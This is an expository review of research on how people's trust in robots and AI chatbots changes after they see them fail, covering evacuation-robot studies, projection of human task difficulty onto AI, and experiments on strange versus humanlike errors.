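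In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants chose whether to use a robot guide in one maze, then chose again for a second. The bad guides either wandered before finding the exit or stopped in a corner far from it. In one version participants could earn up to a dollar for a quick exit, and in the other they had to imagine an emergency they would survive only by getting out in time.

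| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze, imagined emergency | 97% | about 50% |
| Virtual office, imagined fire | 71% | 24% |
| Real building, smoke and alarm | 100% | 100% |

The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time, and the office figures cover only those whose robot displayed no message.

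In both mazes, about half of the people whose robot had failed no longer said they trusted it. When only a bonus was at stake, most of them still used it again. Some were curious, some thought a poor guide was better than none, and some expected it to do better the second time. It made no difference whether the robot had wandered or stopped.

Some people did not recognise a failure when they saw one. Of the participants the office robot led on a detour, 36% said it had done a good job. In pilot runs for the maze study, a few people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not realise that a robot bumping into a wall was stuck. A failure demonstration needs an error that its audience can recognise, which is one practical argument for absurd errors.

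### Why did everyone follow the real robot?

Chance does not explain the difference between 24% and 100%. Only 13 people in the real building had seen the robot navigate badly, but even if the true rate of following it were 79%, all 13 would have done so only about one time in twenty.

Urgency could explain this result, but only if real fear affects people quite differently from imagined fear. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, writes that people in emergencies are tense and confused and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Smoke in a corridor would be more likely to cause this reaction than text on a screen at home. But the people in the virtual office had only 30 seconds, and most of them still abandoned the bad guide. In the mazes, participants abandoned the bad guide more often in the imagined emergency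 than when they were playing for a bonus.

The volunteers may also have lacked a good alternative. They could have gone back to the marked doorway, but the smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot was pointing away from it. Someone who thought the robot was useless might still have gone where it pointed. On the screen there was no smoke, and the other exit was just as near, so ignoring the robot had no disadvantage. That difference alone could account for much of the gap.

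The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. Wagner also said that people seem to believe robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. That belief would be hard to hold after just watching the robot go round in circles, and harder still after hearing that it was broken. Participants may instead have trusted the people behind the robot. A volunteer in a university study could reasonably assume that the organisers would not lead anyone into danger, and could infer from the lettering on the robot that someone had put it there for fires. One participant in the maze study reported trusting the programmers but not the robot. If that was common, seeing the robot fail would not have changed much, because the failure would not have discredited the people behind it.

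The main experiment varied only how well the robot had guided people beforehand, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Robinette and colleagues say they do not know whether the virtual or the physical version is closer to a real fire.

### What people learn at the moment of choice

In both the real building and the virtual office, what happened during the emergency affected people's choices. In the real building, only errors made during the emergency led volunteers to question the robot. In the virtual office, Robinette and colleagues had some of the robots that had taken a detour display an apology or a promise to do better. Right after the detour, neither had a significant effect. During the emergency, both brought the share of followers back to about the level of the efficient robot. (The difference in timing was statistically reliable for the promise but not for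 the apology.)

Giving a reason during the emergency also led significantly more people to follow the robot. It displayed "This exit is closer," though the exit was no closer than the marked one, and nobody tried to check. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, likewise found that explanations made people more inclined to follow a robot that directed them against the movement of a crowd.

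### Knowing that the robot can be wrong

A robot's general admission that it can be wrong seems to offer only weak protection against overtrust. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), the robots said they could be wrong, but people often followed their random advice. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to identify it as enemy or civilian. After hearing the robot's opinion, they could change their answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

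When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers in 58% of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67% online (423 people). In the laboratory, 72% of their first answers were right, compared with 54% of their final answers after a disagreement. Online, the figures were 65% and 41%. People still changed their answers in 65% of cases when the disagreement came from a box-shaped machine that displayed its answers only as text.

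Participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people changed their answers at least partly because they thought the robot competent, rather than simply deferring to authority. People also changed their answers more when they were unsure of their first one, which is sensible if the adviser is better. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Every participant heard the warning, so the experiments did not measure how often people would have changed their answers without it.

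In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), Holbrook calls for "a consistent application of doubt". Such doubt would have helped in this task, where the robot's advice was worthless. But when a system is usually right, doubting every answer equally leads to random rejections, which left one user in the 100-question example with 70 correct answers instead of 80.

People do not defer to machines on everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers for ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Identifying a picture seems more like a machine's work than weighing lives does. But these were written comments, and people who say they distrust an adviser may still follow it, as the players in the cash-bonus maze did.

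### From control rooms to language models

For language models, the most important finding is how narrowly the Berlin trainees generalised from the failures they saw. Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to include failures of every function of an automated system. That is feasible for AFIRA, which had an alarm and a diagnosis. A chatbot takes every request through a single text box, so its users must decide for themselves which tasks belong together. Someone who sees it miscount the letters in a word might become warier of its spelling, its arithmetic or everything it writes. If people generalise as narrowly as the trainees did, seeing the miscount will not reduce their trust in its legal advice.

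The trainees could also check the system's output, which chatbot users often can't do. They had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, they could open the readings with a click, and an experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. Seeing a failure made them use tools they already had. A patient who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may have no similar way to check the answer, and a demonstration can then only make the patient worry or look for another source.

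Little about the emergency applies to chatbots, since people seldom have only 30 seconds to act on a chatbot's answer, but the effect of timing might. Chatbots often give fluent reasons along with an answer, just when the user is deciding whether to accept it. If "This exit is closer" was enough to regain people's trust minutes after a detour, a well-argued paragraph may outweigh the memory of a chatbot's counting mistake. This is conjecture, because nobody in these experiments used a language model. Trust in the people responsible for the machine probably carries over too. An employee whose company has installed a chatbot may assume, as some of the volunteers perhaps did, that somebody responsible must have tested it.

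Most of the failures in these experiments were mistakes a person might also make. A tired watchkeeper can miss a fault, and a guide who does not know a building may walk in circles. The clearest exception was the robot that pointed people into a dark, blocked room. Hardly any human guide would do that, and errors of this kind were the ones that made volunteers doubt the robot. But it made that error during the emergency, when people could see where it was pointing, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the error's strangeness and its timing.

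## Errors no person would make: maths problems and a parenting chatbot

When a parent asked a chatbot which car seat to buy, it gave advice on choosing a brand of baby food. When another parent asked the same question in slightly different words, it explained where in the car to install the seat. Neither answer helps, but a half-listening person might have given the second. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) showed hundreds of parents real errors like these. Parents who saw the stranger errors trusted the chatbot less and were less likely to want to use it, although it was the same chatbot and the answers were about equally useless.

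The economists Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to human projection. People assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI, and that questions that look alike to people also look alike to an AI. When the AI makes a mistake, they draw the same conclusion they would about a person who made it.

### The ability model

The explanation starts with how people judge each other. In Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, everyone has a single level of ability within a subject, and every task has a level of difficulty. People with more ability do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder ones. Failing one of the easiest tasks is strong evidence of low ability because almost everybody solves them, while solving one of the hardest is strong evidence of high ability because few people can. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions when they estimate pupils' ability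 from their answers.

Suppose a tutor meets a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and weak pupils solve 70% and 10%. If the pupil fails an easy task, the chance that the pupil is strong falls from 50% to about 6%:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 0.06

If the pupil fails a hard task, it falls only to about 36%:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 0.36

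The tutor's expectations for other tasks change too. Before any evidence, the tutor should give the pupil a 30% chance of solving the next hard task. That drops to 24% if the pupil fails a hard task and to 12.5% if the pupil fails an easy one.

This reasoning is sound for pupils, but it misleads when a task's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for the machine. Suppose a good AI system solves 90% of both easy and hard tasks, and a poor one solves 60% of both. One failure then lowers the chance that the system is good from 50% to 20%, whether the task was easy or hard.

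| What the observer sees | Chance of the strong type, for a pupil | Chance of the good type, for an AI that does equally well on easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 6% | 20% |
| Fails a hard task | 36% | 20% |
| Solves an easy task | 58% | 60% |
| Solves a hard task | 83% | 60% |

Someone who judges this AI as if it were a pupil will dismiss it when it fails an easy problem and be too impressed when it solves a hard one. They will also read too little into its failure on a hard problem, which is the mistake that matters most for overtrust.

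Projection can be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

When λ is 1, people rely entirely on their sense of what is hard for a person, and when it is 0, they know accurately which tasks are hard for the AI. Some projection is reasonable for someone who has only a vague idea of which tasks those are, and the vaguer the idea, the larger λ should be.

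### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in maths and science, and measured the difficulty of each as the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. It solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average adult. But it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult solved.

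Then they asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on these problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved each one, with a bonus for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions didn't mention difficulty.

People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They expected another person to solve about 85% and 30%. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, and their estimates barely predicted which problems it would get right.

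As problems got harder, expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as expectations of a person. But among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person, expectations fell at almost the same rate as they did for ChatGPT. So although the gentler slope might mean that people only partly projected human abilities onto ChatGPT, they may instead have thought of it as a person who is very good at maths.

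In the last part, participants estimated the chance of success on one more hard problem, saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, failing an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT more than failing a hard one, but the difference was small. At the rate Dreyfuss and Raux estimated, it was about five points on the 100-point scale. Solving a hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

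Five extra points is a small effect for anyone hoping to change an audience's view of AI with a trivial error, and another experiment, which used diagrams, found no extra penalty for easy errors. These results suggest that impressive successes may shape people's view of AI more than silly mistakes do, so projection would help a company that announces a solved olympiad problem more than a critic who points out a miscounted letter.

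### All or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment used two sets of maths problems, one easy for people and one hard. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, the possible ways of dividing the work give these results:

| Who does the work | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Average |
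|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do the easy set, AI the hard set | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI does the easy set, people the hard set | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

The best choice is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects fully can never settle on a split. Suppose the manager gives the AI only the hard problems and sees it solve 66% where people solve 23%. Under the ability model, the manager must conclude that the AI is more able than people and therefore better at the easy problems too, so the manager assigns it those as well. The AI's mediocre record on the easy problems need not change the manager's mind, because the manager has to explain both records with a single level of ability, and the AI's big lead on the hard problems can outweigh its small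 deficit on the easy ones.

Total rejection is stable for a different reason. A manager who never uses the AI never sees how it performs, so nothing corrects a low opinion of it. Failure demonstrations risk causing this kind of rejection, because someone who gives up on a system after one absurd error won't find out where it works.

In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice had solved each one. They then made a final decision for ten problems of each type. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided any suggestion of a person.

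With Morgan, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Only 55% made the best choice with Morgan, compared with 73% with the black box. The Morgan group had seen the AI fail about 12 times on average, including nearly five times on the easy problems, but participants did not learn where to use it from ordinary failures mixed in with successes.

The evidence that the black box improved people's choices is fairly weak. Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment with a larger sample of 309 people, and the black box reduced full adoption but did not increase the share who made the best choice. They concluded that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people. They then repeated the experiment with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school", and got the better result. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it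 after seeing the first results.

The black box may also have worked partly by lowering trust in general. By the end, participants expected Morgan to solve 71% of the easy problems and people to solve 72%. They expected the black box to solve 61% and people 69%. The AI's lead on the hard problems was so large that someone could trust it less overall and still use it there, so a general loss of trust would have led to the right split in this experiment, though not in every setting. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difference in full adoption remained when they adjusted for participants' initial expectations. In the larger sample, people who thought Morgan was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones, even after all 60 rounds. This link had disappeared for the black box, as we would expect if people were projecting less.

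Rejecting the AI was also worse than overusing it in this experiment. Giving it every problem reduced the share solved by 6 percentage points compared with the best split, while never using it reduced the share by 21.5 points. A demonstration that made overusers reject the AI altogether would have left them solving far fewer problems. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make overuse likely, so the ratio between these losses does not generalize to other work.

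### Two useless answers

Dewey, the chatbot in the car-seat example, answers questions about pregnancy and young children on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. It matches the user's question to the closest one on a prepared list and displays the stored answer, which ParentData's staff have already checked, rather than composing new advice. Dewey therefore typically errs by displaying a good answer to a different question.

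Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users asked the same thing and got different useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers had the same median usefulness but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed.

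They then recruited 905 people who had children, were expecting or were trying to conceive. Everyone saw three good answers followed by two bad ones, which were the more reasonable errors for 451 participants and the less reasonable ones for 454. After each answer, participants said how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely it was to answer a random parenting question correctly. At the end they could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles.

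| Outcome | More reasonable errors | Less reasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw the less reasonable errors, and the accuracy they expected fell 80% more. The figures for later use are notable because few experiments follow people after they leave, but they come to only about 15 people against 6.

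Two details of the materials complicate the result. In all five pairs, parents rated the less reasonable answer slightly less useful on average. None of these differences was statistically reliable on its own, and Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for them, but about 26 parents rated each answer, which is too few to rule out a small real difference. Also, parents put the average chance that a sensible person would make even the "reasonable" errors at only 23% to 33%, compared with 16% to 26% for the others. The contrast with a truly humanlike mistake might therefore be larger.

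Less reasonable errors can be safer because users are most likely to catch them. Two users asked whether they could eat chicken salad while pregnant. One got a warning about undercooked chicken liver, which parents rated as the less reasonable misunderstanding. The other got an answer that began "Absolutely, salad can be a healthy and nutritious choice" and went on to discuss leafy greens. A hurried reader could take that as a yes to chicken salad, while few would mistake advice about liver for an answer to their question. Participants still punished the chatbot most for the less reasonable errors.

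### Judging a machine's error by human standards

This is a problem for the usual argument for failure demonstrations. The demonstrator hopes that a strange error will stop people from seeing the system as a person, but people may judge the error by a human standard. If a person answered a question about car seats with a review of baby food, we would think they weren't listening or weren't very bright, and we wouldn't go back to them for advice. A stranger error would make them seem even less reliable. People can therefore reject the system because of a strange error while still assuming that it works like a person.

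Participants who understood the error would have responded differently. Because Dewey matches wording, a parent who gets an answer about baby food can rephrase the question, and should check that any answer addresses it. Nobody explained this to the participants, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation would have changed their reaction. Dreyfuss and Raux think simple disclaimers about what AI does well and badly might make expectations more accurate, but they did not test any.

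The participants' judgments may also have been reasonable. The two groups reached different conclusions about the same chatbot's accuracy, so at least one was wrong, but both saw an unusually bad sample. Two of the five answers they saw were useless, while parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A user who knows nothing about how a chatbot works can at least draw on what they know about people. Starting with no assumptions would avoid this error, but the user would have to learn about the system one task at a time.

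The other way to reduce the mismatch is to change the AI. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that, as well as maximising the quality of answers in training, developers should consider which mistakes most damage people's trust. This would make sense for Dewey, which people abandoned too quickly, but it could do harm with a system that people already overtrust. If developers removed the absurd errors and left the subtle ones that users cannot spot, users would lose the most visible evidence that the system can fail.

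### How far one failure spreads

Dreyfuss and Raux tested projection within maths and within parenting advice. Failure demonstrations are usually meant to make people careful about other subjects too, such as when an AI's miscount of the letters in a word is used to warn people about its legal or medical answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people carry such lessons. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people who have seen an AI answer one question change their expectations about another.

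Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements. When questions were paired at random, most people did not change their estimates, so the researchers had to train a program to find pairs that were likely to change them.

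The Berlin trainees generalised just as narrowly from missed alarms. This and the results on projection suggest that a demonstration can fail both by making people too pessimistic about similar tasks and by not changing their views of different ones.

Wrong answers did change people's estimates more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues used their program to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs, and the average predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic colour question was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This fits the ability model, in which failing something basic casts doubt on everything harder. But this is one example from a program's predictions, and Vafa and colleagues warn against reading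 it as a general rule.

They also point out that a better model can give worse results if people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will assume it can do single-variable calculus too, and will get wrong answers there. A user of the first model will stick to arithmetic and get everything right.

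To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their performance:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A high α represents settings such as medicine, where a user should rely on the model only when nearly certain that it is right. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57. When a user needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

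Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. A score gap of 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs and a program's estimate of what people would think, is weak evidence for this. The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is roughly the average doubt people had about questions the model then got wrong. For GPT-4, that was only about 38%, so people would have expected it to get most of those questions right.

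### Does difficulty for people now predict difficulty for AI?

All of this evidence concerns old systems, and whether projection is a mistake depends on the system. Dreyfuss and Raux got their main results from GPT-3.5, whose failures had almost nothing to do with how hard the problems were for people. They also gave the maths problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4 solved about 98% of the easiest problems and did slightly worse as difficulty rose, so it made few absurd errors. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that people had expected of ChatGPT, so projection would have given people roughly the right pattern for Bard.

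Later comparisons show only limited agreement between human and AI difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, to estimate how hard students would find questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with students' real results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models' own right and wrong answers matched students' difficulties even less well, and many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models find easy questions hard, since a model that answers nearly everything correctly makes few errors to compare with students' errors.

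In Spelling Bee, a *New York Times* puzzle, players make words from a small set of letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard words were for human players and how often models missed them. The correlations were highest for Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini, two of the better models. Human difficulty therefore gives some indication of where models will fail, even on letters and spelling, where language models became famous for absurd mistakes.

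The best recent evidence suggests that projection works within a type of task but fails between types. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave five types of puzzle to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The puzzles were simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by effort, using the time people took and the number of tokens models generated while reasoning.

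Among puzzles of the same type, people and models largely agreed on which took more effort, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The models agreed with each other no more closely than they agreed with people. But when Wang and colleagues pooled all the puzzles, the correlation between people and models turned negative, at −0.51 to −0.32. People spent longest on puzzles that required making 24 from four numbers, which took the models the least effort. Mazes took the models the most effort, but people solved them faster than the average puzzle.

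Someone who sees a model struggle with one maze can therefore sensibly expect it to struggle with a harder maze, but should not conclude that it will struggle with arithmetic. Users also need to know when a model will fail, which effort alone does not show, because a model may reason at length and still be right. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) supports the agreement between human and model effort within a type of task, using problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. But *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cautions that token counts are a coarse measure of how much computation a problem takes, and researchers still dispute what the similarity means.

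*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that process both images and text. Across six types of task, those that were harder for children also tended to be harder for the models, especially the better models. Within each type, the agreement was positive but small. For example, children did relatively better at addition, and the models at fractions. Part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues may come from the choice of tasks, since an overall correlation can change sign when researchers add a maze or leave out an arithmetic puzzle. The conflict may also arise because one study measured effort and the other accuracy.

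For some tasks, how hard people find an item doesn't help predict how hard AI will find it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reviews studies of AI that marks pupils' short written answers. Questions on which human markers disagreed were not necessarily hard for the AI, and some that humans marked consistently were hard for it, partly because of children's spelling. The paper advises schools and test companies to "avoid anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

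Chatbots have learned to count the letters in "strawberry", but current models also still fail at some things that almost anyone can do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions enclosed by lines in an image or the number of separate connected shapes. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three people are a small sample, and the set contains tasks on which models do badly, so the results do not show how common such failures are.

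*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that people can use AI productively only if they can tell in advance where it is reliable, because a system with a high average score is still difficult to use if its weak spots are hard to find. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because the models lack some of the mental processes that produce human performance. It calls for AI failures to be easier to detect and interpret, as well as rarer.

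A failure demonstration could also replace one wrong rule with another. People who see a capable system fail to count the shapes in an image may decide that AI fails at easy tasks and succeeds at hard ones. That rule would be a poor guide to arithmetic problems or mazes, where problems that take people longer usually take models more effort too. The demonstration would be more useful if it showed the same system attempting easy and hard examples of several types of task, so that people could see which types it has trouble with.

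## When strange errors cost no extra trust: an experiment with diagrams

Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents were less willing to use a chatbot after its stranger errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in a later experiment with 577 American adults. Participants saw an AI tool fail at either the simplest or the most complex of ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it. Both groups bid almost the same amount, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that failures on simple diagrams would deter people more.

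### Bidding for the tool

The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or a similar complication. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of the target and someone's written instruction to the tool. They guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning ten cents for each correct guess, and then saw what it drew. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They showed the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, which made the pattern easier to spot. A summary at the end gave the tool's error rate.

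Participants then saw sketches of eight diagrams. For each one, they could pay to write their own instruction for the tool, and they would receive 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. They entered the most they would pay, and the computer picked a random price. If their bid was at least that price, they paid the random price rather than their bid and used the tool. Otherwise, they paid nothing and could not use it.

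This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards honesty because a bid determines whether people buy but not what they pay. Suppose someone thinks the tool has an even chance of success, so that a try is worth 25 cents. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 35, they pay 35 cents for something worth 25. If they bid 10 cents and the price is 20, they miss an average gain of 5 cents. A bid of 25 cents avoids both mistakes. (Someone who dislikes gambling would bid a little less.)

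### What people bid

Bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the tool's record justified. In this table, the value of a try is 50 cents multiplied by the success rate participants had seen.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The value of a try fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants' caution, or doubt that they could write a good instruction, could explain why bids were low, but it less easily explains why they fell so little. Participants probably also relied on their existing views of AI, which ten diagrams could change only slightly.

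People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and people who had seen errors on complex ones bid $0.25. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161), and it was no larger when the tool had made several errors.

This result rules out a large penalty for strange errors but not a small one. Anthis and colleagues planned the sample to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, or 5 cents, which is almost as much as the drop between one error and five. Given the standard error of about a cent, the true penalty could be as high as 3 cents. Dreyfuss and Raux found an extra penalty of about five percentage points for failing an easy maths problem. That would take only 2.5 cents off the value of a try in this experiment, so the two results may be consistent.

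The errors also differed only mildly in strangeness. Most adults could draw the seven boxes and a fork in the "hard" diagrams, so failing on those was fairly strange too.

Strange errors did seem to affect what people said about AI. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and their ratings fell further if they had seen errors on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). The test looked only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, so people may have thought a little less of AI while valuing this particular tool about the same.

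Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, however, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. They also bid 9 cents less than regular followers of AI news who had seen the same errors. Perhaps the regular followers already knew that AI can fail at simple things. If so, failure demonstrations would mostly affect people who have heard least about AI. But this analysis was not planned, and its standard errors are surprisingly small for so few people. The researchers may have counted each person's eight bids as independent evidence, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

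None of these tests measures calibration. Someone who had seen the tool fail only at simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. Their average bid might then stay the same even though they had learned where the tool fails.

### Expected errors and predictable errors

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment means that a tool's errors fall where the user expects them, and clarity means that the user can tell with some confidence where they fall. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve because people need fewer examples to understand a tool that behaves as they expect. But people can also achieve clarity through experience or because the pattern of errors is obvious.

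People can rely on a tool that isn't like a person. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, yet people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams matched expectations less well, but both error patterns were about equally clear. If people mainly want to know when a tool will fail, participants had little reason to bid differently.

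An older study shows that people can work with an AI whose errors are unlike a human's if they understand when those errors occur. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers gave an AI arbitrary weaknesses. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No human soldier would fail in that way, but participants who understood the rule could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) likewise found that people's mental models of an AI, and their results with it, depended on how simple and how random its errors were.

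The diagram experiment did not vary how clear the pattern of errors was, so it cannot confirm the explanation. Anthis and colleagues propose to test it by hiding the pattern, for instance by making the tool fail when a label contains an unusual character. They expect hidden patterns to reduce reliance more than errors on simple tasks do. If they are right, demonstrations that let people predict the next failure will improve calibration more than demonstrations that only surprise them.

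### Why an earlier experiment found the opposite

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found that errors on easy items did more damage. They showed 225 people short sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as describing one or the other. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy to label, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product. In three of the five groups, eight of the 30 labels were wrong, an accuracy of 73%. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and then estimated how many had been right.

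| Where the eight errors fell | Estimated accuracy | Labels accepted among the ten sentences of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 67% |

In the last column of each row, only two of the ten labels were right, so a perfect judge would have accepted 20%. Participants caught nearly all the errors on easy sentences but missed many of the others. Nobody told them the right answers, and some said they had agreed when in doubt. Errors on easy sentences therefore did more damage to trust largely because people noticed them. In the diagram experiment, participants could compare every drawing with the sketch and then saw the error rate, so errors on complex diagrams were just as visible.

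Successes also counted differently. When every label was right, participants who saw a mixture of easy and ambiguous sentences estimated the accuracy at only 82%, compared with 95% among those who saw only easy ones. Participants gave little credit for a correct label on an ambiguous sentence because they could not tell that it was correct. But a tool that failed to draw a diagram with three boxes and then drew one with seven boxes and a fork had visibly done something harder, which may have made up for some of the failure. In the earlier example of the tutor, a pupil who fails an easy task has a 6% chance of being strong, but this rises to 25% if the pupil also solves a hard one. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment saw the same three good answers whichever errors followed, so the stranger errors did not come with more impressive successes.

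Another possible reason is that Papenmeier and colleagues asked what people believed, while Anthis and colleagues asked them to pay. This fits the diagram experiment, where people's survey opinions changed but their bids did not. It also fits *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), in which people said they were less willing to reuse a chatbot after it hallucinated (made something up) than after it made an ordinary factual error. But the parents changed their behavior as well as their opinions, so the difference between belief and choice cannot be the whole explanation.

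The kind of choice may matter more. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tasks where people decide case by case whether to use a system from tasks where they must accept or reject it as a whole. Parents chose between a chatbot and a collection of articles, so a strange error might well put them off the chatbot altogether. Bidders looked at one diagram at a time, so they could use whatever they had learned about where the tool failed.

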